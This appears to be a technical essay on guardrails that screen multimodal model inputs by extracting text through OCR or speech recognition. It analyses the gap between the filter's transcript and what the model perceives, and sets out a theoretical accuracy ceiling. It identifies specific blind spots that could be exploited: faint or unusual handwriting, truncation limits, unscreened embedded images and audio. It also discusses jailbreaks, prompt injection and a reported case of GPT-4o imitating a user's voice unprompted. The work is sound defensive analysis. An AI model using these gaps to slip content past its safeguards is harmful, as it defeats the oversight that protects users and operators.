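# When a guardrail's extracted text differs from what a multimodal model perceives

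## What do the filter and the model each receive?

Multimodal language models accept pictures, documents and sound as well as typed text. Companies that run them usually add a guardrail, a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Many guardrails take only text, so another tool must first turn an uploaded picture or recording into words for the guardrail to check. The model receives the original file. If the words don't match the file's content, the guardrail has approved something other than what the model will process.

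Suppose a user sends an assistant a 2,000-by-1,500-pixel photo of a handwritten note and asks for help. The service uses that one file for both the filter and the model.

### The note as a string

The guardrail's copy of the photo goes to optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and transcribes text in an image. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage OCR system from Baidu. First, a detection network marks the regions that contain writing, and the system crops each one to a strip 48 pixels high. A recognition network then condenses each strip into a left-to-right row of feature vectors, which a decoder converts into characters. The combined lines form a string that omits the drawing in the margin and the colour of the paper.

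Both stages can fail. The second network never receives text that the first one misses, and its output can change with how tightly the text is cropped. When Zhang and colleagues varied the margin around the same piece of text, their best model gave the same output at every margin for only 75% of samples. Handwriting is also harder to read than print. On the team's own benchmark, the same model scored 94.1% on printed English and 67.8% on handwritten English.

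The string then goes to a text classifier, which gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. If any score exceeds the threshold for its category, the service blocks the upload. The classifier never receives the photo, so it cannot recover anything that OCR dropped or garbled.

### The note as patches

The service preprocesses the model's copy, which can mean resizing, cropping or resampling it before the model receives it. The rules differ from company to company. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to the company's Claude models, measures images in visual tokens, which are blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. At full size the note would need 72 × 54 = 3,888 tokens. Models on Anthropic's standard tier accept at most 1,568, so the service shrinks the photo to 1,269 by 952 pixels. The smaller photo needs 1,564 tokens, but small writing in it may be harder to read.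 The service then adds a blank strip on the right to fill out the last column of blocks, following the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. Newer Claude models have a higher limit and take the note at its original size.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. On GPT-6 Astra, the lowest level shrinks the same photo to 512 by 384 pixels, and the highest does not resize it. The image the model receives therefore depends on both the model and the setting.

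The next step is the encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels or sound into the numbers the language model works on. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models of this kind, gives the standard account. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. Further layers pass information between the patches, so the vector for a patch containing half a letter also reflects the patch containing the other half. The result is a sequence of vectors v₁, …, vₘ. A language model ordinarily predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Here it also uses the picture's vectors.

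Some multimodal models have no separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through what is essentially one matrix multiplication. The larger models in that family use an image encoder with 550 million parameters.

Neither design produces a transcript as an intermediate step. The model can write one if the user asks, but it has no internal transcript to compare with the OCR output. This is partly why it is hard to measure how the OCR output differs from what the model perceives.

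### A voice message

Audio also takes two paths. The guardrail's copy goes to automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns speech into a transcript. Whisper, a widely used ASR model, first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. According to *DiCoW* (2025), 30 seconds of audio become 3,000 time steps, each with 80 or 128 pitch bands. An encoder then compresses the chart, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time.

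How the decoder picks a token matters for what follows. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the formula:

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, h, c)

Here yᵢ is the next token, y₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens already written, h the encoded sound and c a few prompt tokens that specify, among other things, whether Whisper should transcribe or translate. The transcript therefore depends on both the sound and which words tend to follow others, so Whisper can transcribe an unclear word as a likely one. Language models that do OCR have the same weakness. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a handwriting benchmark, aims to identify where their output stops matching the image and becomes "plausible correction". When Zhang and colleagues tested for invented text, their OCR system gave clean output 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 78% of the time.

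The main model receives the audio directly rather than as a transcript. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that turns each second of audio into about 12.5 tokens and puts them in one sequence with the image and text tokens. A 30-second message becomes about 375 tokens, each a vector computed from the sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a large commercial product that uses both paths, in which one network receives text, images and audio while the moderation model receives a transcript of the audio.

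### Terms and notation

The extractor is the tool that turns a file into text for the guardrail. It may be OCR, ASR or a captioning model, which writes a short description of a picture. Extraction-based moderation means checking the extractor's text instead of the original input.

When a user uploads an input x, an extractor turns it into text, E(x). The filter applies its decision rule g to that text, so its verdict, pass or block, is g(E(x)). The language model acts on V(x), which is what reaches it after x is preprocessed and encoded. Every problem peculiar to extraction-based moderation arises because the filter never receives V(x).

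Perception-matched moderation means checking the input in the form the main model receives, or as close to it as possible. Methods differ in how close they come. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail that takes text, images, video and audio directly, so no content is lost in a separate extraction step. It returns a safe-or-unsafe label, the rules broken and a written explanation. But this kind of guardrail does its own resizing and encoding, so its version of the input may differ from the protected model's V(x). *PGuard* (2026) comes closer, with a guardrail that uses the protected model's internal states at chosen layers to compute risk scores for every position in the sequence.

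OmniGuard is also a guard model, a model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. *ProGuard* (2025) traces guard models from text-only systems such as WildGuard to later ones that also accept images, such as Llama Guard 3 Vision. The term doesn't specify what input the model judges, and many guard models receive only E(x).

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Either rate is nearly useless without the other, since a guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports a test that replaced the harmful content in a set of inputs with meaningless filler and ran the guardrails again. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general model used as a guard, still flagged practically all of the text, text-with-image and text-with-audio inputs and half of those with video,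 for an average false-alarm rate of 87%. The model had caught all of the harmful text in the original inputs, but this result suggests that the harmful content had little to do with it.

A small false-alarm rate can also block many harmless files. Suppose a platform gets a million uploads a day, a thousand of them harmful. A guardrail with a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate lets 50 harmful files through and blocks almost 20,000 harmless ones.

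A guardrail that classifies extracted text can miss harmful content either because the extractor left it out of E(x) or because g misclassified it. A better classifier fixes only the second problem, and the miss rate for the whole system does not separate the two.

### Three readers

The note has another reader besides the extractor and the model, namely the person looking at it. Any two of the three can disagree.

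How far the extractor and the model part ways depends heavily on the handwriting. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, compared conventional text-recognition services with multimodal models. On ten samples of neat modern English writing, Microsoft's Azure Layout got 3.9% of characters wrong and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 4.0%. On all the handwritten pages in the benchmark, many of them centuries old and in a wide range of languages, the figures were 49.1% and 28.5%, and GPT-5.1 did worse than either at 59.5%. So a tidy note probably reads the same on both paths. With a difficult one there is no safe assumption about which reader gets more of it. (Transcription is also only a proxy here, because a model may respond to writing it could not copy out correctly.)

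The person's reading can differ from both the filter's and the model's. The note is a typographic image, which carries its message in written words, so a person can usually check what it says. An adversarial perturbation is much harder for a person to check because it is a small change to an image or sound, computed to alter a model's reading, and may be too slight to notice.

Which disagreement matters depends on what the filter is for. One purpose is to protect a model from its own user. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. The user wrote the note and knows what it asks for, so it doesn't matter what a bystander could make out in the photo. The relevant comparison is between E(x) and V(x). If the request is in V(x) but missing from E(x), the filter lets it through to the model. Words that are in E(x) but missing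 from V(x) cause at most a false alarm.

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Suppose the note came in the post and the user wants only a summary. A malicious line in it works because the model reads it and the user overlooks it; a user who had spotted the line could have left it out. Often no person looks at the content at all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), for example, deals with web pages, emails and documents that an AI agent fetches for itself. In these cases the extractor needs to return whatever the model reads, because an extractor that reliably returned what a careful person would see could still miss the injected line.

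The classifier also has to detect injected instructions, which may contain nothing harmful in themselves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, gives the examples of a support bot that recommends a competitor and a translation tool that emits code. A classifier for hate or violence would pass the instruction in either case, even if E(x) contained every word of it.

Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding instructions from an application or a user. The categories therefore overlap, and a user can also commit an injection. This is usually called direct prompt injection, while indirect prompt injection arrives in outside content. The OECD's summary of a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists direct and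 indirect prompt injection alongside a separate category of misuse violations. For a filter, it is more practical to distinguish the two terms by who the adversary is, because that determines whom the filter protects. Under this distinction, the adversary is the user in a jailbreak and a third party in a prompt injection.

When a platform moderates what people see, the standard is what a person would read in the image, and there may be no main model to protect. If the platform uses a multimodal model as its moderator, that model replaces the extractor and needs to read what people read. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,700 images with harmful messages that at least two of three annotators could read. Of the 200 images in irregular handwriting, GPT-5 labelled 95.4% safe and transcribed the message in 15.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 60.8% safe and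 transcribed 44.4%. Both models date from 2025, and the handwriting came from communities that work at evading moderation, so the rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary notes. They do show that the seriousness of a misreading depends on what the filter is for. Failing to read a harmful message is serious when the platform shows the image to the public, but less so when a user sends the image to GPT-5 as a request, because GPT-5 usually wouldn't be able to read the request either.

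## Who filters extracted text, and why?

OpenAI has described two products, GPT-4V in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, in which the filter received extracted text while the model received the original file. OpenAI's services have changed since then, but the descriptions show how a company that could build a multimodal model came to moderate it through text.

### GPT-4V and the words in a picture

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. A user could get around a filter on typed prompts by uploading a picture of a question. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives a request for bomb-making instructions as an example. OpenAI therefore ran images through an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores on the extracted text, in addition to checking the typed prompt. It also checked for explicit pictures, using a system modelled on the one for its image generator, DALL·E.

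OpenAI was much less confident about finding jailbreaks through text, because some put part of their reasoning into the image, either as a screenshot of written instructions or as visual cues. OpenAI wrote that this made text-based heuristics infeasible: "We must rely on the capability of the visual system itself." Visual cues do leave OCR little or nothing to transcribe, but OCR should return most of the words in a screenshot of a complete written jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't explain why text-based heuristics would be infeasible in that case.

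To test the model, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It did the same with a dataset of prompts that the model should refuse. On those prompts, the model and a separate refusal system together met OpenAI's internal target of 100% refusals. In another test, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice after extra training that included prompts with pictures in place of harmful words.

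The first figure combines the model's trained refusals with the refusal system, and the second covers only the model's own answers, so neither is a miss rate for the OCR check. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

### GPT-4o and the transcript

With GPT-4o, OpenAI applied the same idea to speech. Its existing moderation model checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked the reply if either contained harmful language. OpenAI also ran an additional check for erotic and violent speech on the transcript of the user's request.

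Some risks, such as a change of voice, don't show up in a transcript. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI built a classifier that compared the output voice with the approved one as the model spoke. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI also built filters to block music. The company could evidently run classifiers on live audio, but for harmful speech it used the text classifier it already had.

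The safety tests relied on text as well. OpenAI used a speech generator to read its existing text prompts aloud to GPT-4o, then transcribed the spoken answers and graded the transcripts with a text classifier. This classifier would have passed a reply that was harmful only in its tone. The share of answers graded "not unsafe" was 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, and the scores for avoiding unnecessary refusals were 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio. GPT-4o's safety training therefore carried over to speech almost intact, at least on these prompts, but the scores don't measure how often the transcript filter missed something.

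OpenAI notes that the speech generator may cause some wrong answers, because formulas and code are awkward to read aloud. It also notes that synthetic speech may differ from what users send, which can include background noise, people talking over each other and a wider range of intonation. OpenAI tested 27 English voices from many countries and found no difference in safety behaviour, but it saw anecdotal signs that safety weakened with poor recordings, noise and echoes.

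These caveats matter even more for the filter than for the model. The tests used clean synthetic speech, which is about the easiest kind to transcribe, so the transcripts were unlikely to differ much from what the model perceived.

### What the main services accept now

*Protect* (2025), which introduces a guardrail for text, images and audio, describes existing systems as "almost exclusively text-based". That was already out of date for images at the largest providers when the paper appeared in October 2025. OpenAI's moderation service had accepted images for a year (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024), and Amazon Web Services (AWS) had made its image filters generally available that March (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). AWS said it added them because a text filter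 could catch a harmful description but miss a picture of the same thing.

The description still fits audio well. The comparison below uses four developer guides as they stood between June and October 2026: OpenAI's *Moderation*, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* and Microsoft's quickstart for its multimodal Content Safety service.

| Service | Images | Image with typed text | Audio |
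|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Moderation | Yes, for 6 of 13 categories | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Yes, in preview | No | No |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, if the developer switches it on | Takes both; no word on joint scoring | No mention |
| Microsoft, Content Safety | Yes | Yes, along with OCR text | No mention |

A "yes" for images may cover only some categories. OpenAI's six image categories cover violence, self-harm and sexual content. Hate, harassment, sexual content involving minors and advice on breaking the law are text only, and an image sent without text scores 0 in all of them. If the handwritten note from the previous section asked how to shoplift, a photo of it sent alone would score 0 for illicit advice, however neat the writing was. A developer who wants that category checked has to extract the text first. In 2024 OpenAI said it was working on image support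 for more categories, but in August 2026 the guide still listed the same six.

Other image filters limit how much text they extract from a picture. Microsoft's service can run OCR and assess the extracted text together with the image and any accompanying text, but it recognises at most 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) and drops the rest. The AWS filter evaluates only the first 100 words in an image, and AWS doesn't explain how the filter finds them or decides which come first. The main model has no 100-word cut-off. A single-spaced typed page has around 500 words, so both services would leave most of it unchecked.

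According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the service launched in February 2025, began screening the text of Word, PowerPoint and Excel files that June, and added images in preview in June 2026. It still skips images embedded in files, so if someone pastes the photo of the note into a Word document, Model Armor checks the typed text but not the photo.

Model Armor's coverage also depends on how a developer connects it. According to Google Cloud's integration guide, only the direct connection accepts images. Most of the ready-made integrations with other Google products, including the one for Gemini models on Google's agent platform, scan only text, though one also accepts documents. A developer could therefore turn on Model Armor for a Gemini model that accepts images without having those images screened.

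Audio has the largest gap. OpenAI and Google explicitly exclude audio. AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock*, the technical reference for what a Bedrock guardrail can receive, lists only an image field and a text field. Microsoft applies its guardrails to every model it sells on its Foundry platform, except for prompts and replies that go through "audio models such as Whisper". The scope of that exception is unclear. Whisper is the only model it names, but a similar exception on a 2025 Microsoft page also covers GPT-4o's real-time audio, which suggests that spoken conversations are exempt too.

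AWS does sell a check that uses tone and pitch as well as words, a feature of its transcription service described in *Detecting toxic speech*. But it was designed for gaming and social platforms and is available only for batches of recordings in US English. A developer relying on these services for a live voice assistant would have to transcribe the speech and send the transcript to a text filter, much as OpenAI did in 2024.

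Guardrail toolkits, which developers assemble themselves, support both approaches. Invariant Labs offers an OCR function that lets developers write rules about the text in images. NVIDIA's toolkit passes the image itself to a vision model judge, and its sample configuration uses GPT-4o mini as both the judge and the main model.

All of this concerns tools for outside developers. The guides don't cover what OpenAI, Google or Microsoft run inside their own assistants, which may be quite different.

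### The case for extraction

The strongest reason for extracting text is that companies already have good tools for judging it. An extractor lets them use their existing classifiers, written policies, tuned thresholds and test datasets for pictures and sound. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reused its existing moderation model and converted old prompts to speech so that it could reuse its test sets too.

Text filters also come with more published evidence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results on text for all 13 categories, but none on images. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless content across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These give developers some idea of how the filter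 will perform on text, but they have to test it on images themselves. The text scores don't account for the extractor's mistakes, however.

Cost is another motive. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (2024), a Microsoft blog post by a former employee who signs as dybe, describes organisations that ran OCR on images and scored the text in-house before sending anything to GPT-4V. If they blocked an image, they didn't pay for GPT-4V to process it. The same text could go to a second detector that looks for names, health records or financial details. OCR also records where each word is, so software can mask a social security number in the picture. The saving on moderation is smaller today because OpenAI's moderation service accepts images and is free. The saving matters more to a company that can't send its files to an outside service.

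Latency is a weaker argument for filtering text than it first appears, because even a quick text classifier can't start until the extractor has produced some text. *Protect* names chained checks as a cause of delay. Text does have the advantage that a service can check it in pieces as it arrives. Google Cloud added this for text in preview in May 2026, while the AWS detector for tone and pitch has to work on finished recordings. Speed matters a lot in conversation, where GPT-4o answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average. But OpenAI's voice classifier kept up with live audio, so a check on raw sound doesn't have to be slow.

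Text filters have a clearer advantage in language coverage. OpenAI's 2024 moderation model beat its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, with some of the largest gains in Telugu and Bengali, while the AWS speech detector handles one variety of English. But a text filter can only cover a language if the extractor does too. Some services add a translation step. Google tested Model Armor's safety and prompt-injection filters in nine languages, warns that quality may vary in others, and mentions a translation process for non-English requests. A voice message in Hungarian might therefore be transcribed and then translated before it reaches a classifier.

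The last reason is that people can read extracted text. dybe cites Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance, which extracts text from images in Teams chats and Exchange emails and flags risky content for compliance staff. Their monitoring had previously missed text inside images. A score alone is less helpful. OpenAI recommends its moderation scores for audit trails and human-review queues, and its guide shows a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. A reviewer can see from that score how confident the classifier was, but not which part of the frame it responded to. People can search for an extracted sentence, quote it in an appeal and compare it with the written policy.

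But the log contains the extracted text, E(x), not the upload. If OCR missed the line that made the upload harmful, the log shows a harmless note, and a reviewer who relies on it will repeat the filter's mistake. The reviewer also needs the original file, which means storing users' photos and recordings for longer and creates privacy problems.

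## When can no filter on extracted text succeed?

A harmful upload and a harmless one can produce the same extracted text. Suppose one user uploads a photo of a note with a harmful request in pencil too faint for OCR to detect, and another uploads a photo of a blank sheet. Both photos give an empty string, so a filter that receives only the string has to treat them alike.

Suppose a harmful file x₁ and a harmless file x₀ have the same extracted text, so E(x₁) = E(x₀). Then g(E(x₁)) = g(E(x₀)) for every decision rule g, and the filter either blocks both files, which is a false alarm on x₀, or passes both, which is a miss on x₁. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the filter still blocks each file with the same probability p. Its expected accuracy on the pair is ½(p + (1 − p)) = ½.

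### The accuracy ceiling

If an extractor produced the same text for every file, a filter on that text could not tell harmful files from harmless ones. Real extractors do better, so the limit on a filter depends on how often harmful and harmless files produce the same text.

Let P be the probability distribution of the texts that an extractor produces from harmful files, and Q the distribution of those it produces from harmless files. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of texts A:

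TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all sets A

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text comes from both kinds of file. When the possible texts form a list, TV is half the sum of |P(t) − Q(t)| over every text t.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmful files that a filter blocks and the harmless files that it passes. Blocking everything scores 50%, and so does passing everything. The best balanced accuracy that any filter on the extracted text can reach is

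½(1 + TV)

a result that Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, state for images that a model has already preprocessed.

In the proof, a filter is the set A of texts it blocks. It blocks a share P(A) of the harmful files and passes a share 1 − Q(A) of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)). By definition, P(A) − Q(A) can't exceed TV, and it equals TV when A contains exactly the texts more probable under P than under Q. A filter that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic filters, so its balanced accuracy can't exceed that of the best filter in the mixture.

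Equivalently, the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − TV. A service can move its threshold to trade one kind of error for the other, but it can't get the sum below 1 − TV.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. For TV, this holds because anyone who has the file can run the extractor and then apply any test that works on the text, so the texts can't be easier to tell apart than the files were. The same goes for each further step. If a service transcribes a Hungarian voice message and then translates the transcript, the translation may lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

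### A worked example

Suppose an extractor's output falls into three kinds, with these probabilities:

| Output | Harmful images | Harmless images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 1, so TV is 0.5 and the ceiling is 75%.

We can also get this figure by pairing each harmful image with a harmless one, matching their extracted text wherever possible. In 40% of the pairs neither image gives any text, and in 10% both give harmless text. In this matching half, every filter is right about exactly one image per pair. At best, it is right about both images in the remaining pairs, so its maximum accuracy is ½ × 50% + ½ × 100% = 75%.

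Two different filters reach this ceiling. On the platform described earlier, with a million uploads a day of which a thousand are harmful, a filter that blocks only harmful text misses 500 harmful images and blocks no harmless ones. A filter that blocks any image containing text misses 400 harmful images but also blocks 99,900 harmless ones. The ceiling can't be used to choose between them, though few platforms would choose the second.

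Now suppose that the people who send harmful images learn which kinds of writing the extractor fails to read, and the probabilities for harmful images become 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the same as for harmless images. TV is then 0, and the ceiling is 50% however good the classifier is. The first filter misses all 1,000 harmful images. The second catches 100 of them and still blocks 99,900 harmless ones.

Ordinary accuracy would not show this collapse. After the change, the first filter passes everything, but it still classifies 99.9% of uploads correctly because nearly all of them are harmless.

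Only the senders' behaviour changes, while the extractor and the classifier stay the same. TV therefore depends on the mix of files as well as the extractor, and a value from one test set may not hold for another. For instance, TV would probably have been higher for OpenAI's clean synthetic speech for GPT-4o than for speech from a noisy street.

The example also simplifies by treating all texts of one kind as interchangeable. Harmless text from harmful images may differ subtly from harmless text from ordinary images, and a classifier could use those differences. Sorting texts into three kinds is a form of processing that discards any such differences, so it can understate TV.

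TV is hard to measure directly because nobody could list the probability of every possible transcript. But a working filter gives a lower limit. If it has a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, TV on those files must be at least 0.93. A poor filter gives much less information, because the fault could be in the extractor or the classifier.

### How different files come to share a text

Some content never gets into E(x), because OCR misses a line, the service cuts the text off at a fixed length, or the picture contains no words. The remaining text is then often identical to the text from a harmless file, or empty. An empty string is a warning sign only where harmless files rarely produce one, but on a platform full of holiday photos, OCR normally returns one.

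In a substitution, the extractor writes something other than what the file contains, such as a likely word in place of an unclear one. This is harder to notice than an omission because the result is a complete, ordinary sentence. A substitution limits what a filter can achieve only when it produces text that harmless files also produce. If an extractor always turned a certain threat into the same odd string, and harmless files never produced that string, a filter could learn to block it even though the transcript was wrong. Plausible errors are therefore worse than gibberish, and an extractor's error rate is only a rough guide to how much it limits the filter.

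The extractor can also get every word right but lose the context that gave the words their meaning. For example, "See you at school tomorrow" could appear over a photo of a packed lunch or a photo of a gun, and OCR would return the same string for both. A better OCR tool might well fix an omission or a substitution, but it wouldn't help here. A filter could tell the two files apart only if the extractor also described the photo and mentioned the gun.

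### Where the ceiling doesn't apply

The bound covers only filters that receive E(x) alone. If a service also checks the typed prompt, the model's answer, the account's history or the image itself, the bound depends on the TV for the combined signals, which can't be lower than the TV for the text alone. In the example, after the senders have adapted, the text gives a ceiling of 50%. Suppose a separate detector flags 80% of the harmful images and 30% of the harmless ones. Even this fairly bad detector raises the combined TV to at least 0.5, which brings the ceiling back to 75% or more.

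Repeated uploads from the same account are another signal. In the original example, each harmful image has a 50% chance of giving harmful text. If those chances are independent, a filter on harmful text misses all three of an account's harmful images only one time in eight. But a sender who finds a style the extractor can't read will probably keep using it, in which case the chances aren't independent.

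Researchers had a similar argument in 2023 about detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that the TV between AI and human writing limits the performance of every possible detector, and that this limit falls as the two become more alike. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same quantity. As long as the TV for a single text is above zero, the TV for a collection of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. Both results are correct, but the second helps a guardrail only if the TV for one file is above zero. If it is zero, it stays zero for any number of independent uploads, so the filter gains nothing from seeing more of them.

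The ceiling also does not measure how often harmful and harmless files produce the same extracted text in practice. Ordinary users might almost never send such files, while someone trying to get past the filter might send little else. Only measurements on particular extractors and kinds of file can show how common they are.

Nor does a higher ceiling mean better results. A guard that takes the raw image has a ceiling at least as high as that of a filter on text extracted from it, but the ceiling assumes a perfect decision rule, and real classifiers have limited computing power and training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes such limits into account. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that an observer can use, X the data, and Y what the observer wants to predict. The usable information is the amount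 by which X improves the observer's best predictions:

I𝒱(X → Y) = H𝒱(Y | ∅) − H𝒱(Y | X)

Here H𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error, measured by logarithmic loss, that any rule in 𝒱 can achieve with X, and H𝒱(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, the difference H𝒱(Y | ∅) − H𝒱(Y | X) is the ordinary mutual information, which processing X can't increase, but if 𝒱 is restricted, processing can increase the difference. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains as much information as the plain text, though a language classifier can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

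OCR converts the text in an image into a form that a text classifier can use. A company with an excellent text classifier and a mediocre image classifier may therefore get better results by extracting the text first, even though extraction can lower the best theoretically possible performance but never raise it. The bound shows that some of a text filter's failures can't be fixed by any better text classifier, but it doesn't establish whether a guard on the raw input would do better in practice.

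Even extracting every word correctly wouldn't make filtering perfect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering a language model's prompts and outputs.

### What reaches the model

The bound is about E(x) alone. Whether a missed file does any harm depends on V(x) as well, and on what the model can do with it. That gives four cases:

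| | The model registers the content | The model doesn't register it |
|---|---|---|
| E(x) contains it | The filter can block the file. If it doesn't, the classifier is at fault. | The filter may block a file that would have had no effect on the model: a false alarm. |
| E(x) lacks it | The file passes and the model may act on it: the dangerous miss. | The file passes and has no effect on the model. |

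A low ceiling can overstate the danger to the model. In the original example, OCR returned nothing for 400 of the thousand harmful images. If the model could read only a quarter of those, 100 would be dangerous misses and the other 300 would have no effect on it. All 400 would matter for a platform that shows the images to the public.

"Registers" is a stronger condition than "receives". *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) argues that a language model trained on text can use only part of the information in an image or sound, even when the encoder preserves more. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output, may recover a detail that the language model can't use. So finding the content in V(x) doesn't prove that the model could act on it.

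Files can also move between the cases when a company changes its model. Newer Claude models, for example, process the photo of the note at full size instead of shrinking it. If OCR missed small writing that the older model couldn't read either, an upgrade could make a harmless omission dangerous without any change to the filter. A guardrail test run before the upgrade wouldn't reveal this.

### The same problem in network security

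Network engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system copies the traffic on a network and searches the copy for signs of an attack, while the destination machine processes the traffic itself. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that the monitor and the machine could reconstruct different data from the same traffic. (Vern Paxson, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described several of the same attacks at about the same time.)

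They used "evasion" for cases in which the machine accepts data that the monitor rejects, which corresponds to the dangerous miss. "Insertion" is the reverse, where only the monitor accepts the data, and it corresponds to content that is in E(x) but doesn't reach the model. Insertion can cause misses as well as false alarms. These monitors searched for known strings, and one extra letter in the middle of a string was enough to prevent a match. If an extractor invents words, they could likewise cause a classifier to miss the harmful text around them.

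Making the monitor stricter about what it accepted reduced insertion but increased evasion. Similarly, raising an OCR tool's confidence threshold removes more invented words but also more faint real ones.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products and found serious flaws in all of them. None detected the test attack when it arrived in fragmented packets, which are a normal part of internet traffic. They also warned operators that a monitor's replay of a session might not show what really happened. A reviewer reading a log of extracted text has the same problem.

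Many of the flaws were bugs with easy fixes. Others were what they called ambiguities, where the monitor couldn't determine from the traffic alone how the destination would handle it. Of the nine ambiguities they listed, six depended on the destination's operating system, two on the layout of the network and one on the destination's settings. To resolve them, the monitor needed a second source of information.

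A guardrail faces the same kind of ambiguity. The file doesn't show which model will process it, or whether a developer has set GPT-6 Astra to its lowest or highest level of detail. The problem is harder than it was in 1998 in one way, because internet protocols have written standards for what a machine should accept, but no standard defines what a model should perceive in a photo. It is also easier in some ways, because a guardrail can hold a file back until it has finished checking, and the company that runs it usually chooses the model and its settings. The monitors of 1998 only observed traffic, often with little information about the machines they were protecting.

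## Why do OCR, vision models and people read the same picture of text differently?

On a clean scan of printed text, OCR, a multimodal model and a person nearly always agree on the words. They begin to disagree when the writing is tiny, faint, partly covered or made of something other than pen strokes, because they use different methods to turn marks into words.

### OCR finds text before it reads it

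Like the Baidu system described earlier, OCR software first detects writing and then recognises it. The detector typically scores each small area of the picture and keeps the areas above a threshold, so it either keeps a faint line or drops it. The system then cuts those areas into lines. Older systems also cut each line into single characters before identifying them, which worked well for print but badly for joined handwriting. Newer ones recognise a whole line at once. Finally, the software puts the lines in order.

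This procedure assumes that text is made of strokes that contrast with the background, that it runs in lines, and that each line makes sense without the rest of the picture.

### A model finds text while it writes

A multimodal model has no separate text detector, so its language model receives every image patch, whether the patch shows a word or a cloud. The language model finds the text through its attention heads. These small components determine which earlier positions, including the image patches, the model draws information from when it writes each token.

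*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identified attention heads that consistently focus on the image patches containing the relevant text, and showed that redirecting them could improve a model's answers about text in pictures. It treats these "OCR heads" as distinct from the heads that copy words from a typed prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found instead that the two sets overlap in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that extra training in transcription mostly changes how strongly existing heads act. If that is right, a model reads text in a picture with many of the same heads it uses to copy typed text.

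Because this search happens as the model writes, it can depend on the request. A model might transcribe a line in the margin when asked for all the text but ignore it when asked to describe the picture. OCR runs the same way whatever the user typed.

### Which kinds of writing separate them

Small print should favour OCR, as long as the detector finds it. OCR can enlarge each line separately, while a model gets the whole page at one scale, in blocks of fixed size. If letters are 10 pixels high, a 28-pixel block can hold eight or more of them, and the encoder has to fit them all into one vector. (Enlarging a line doesn't restore detail that the photo never captured.)

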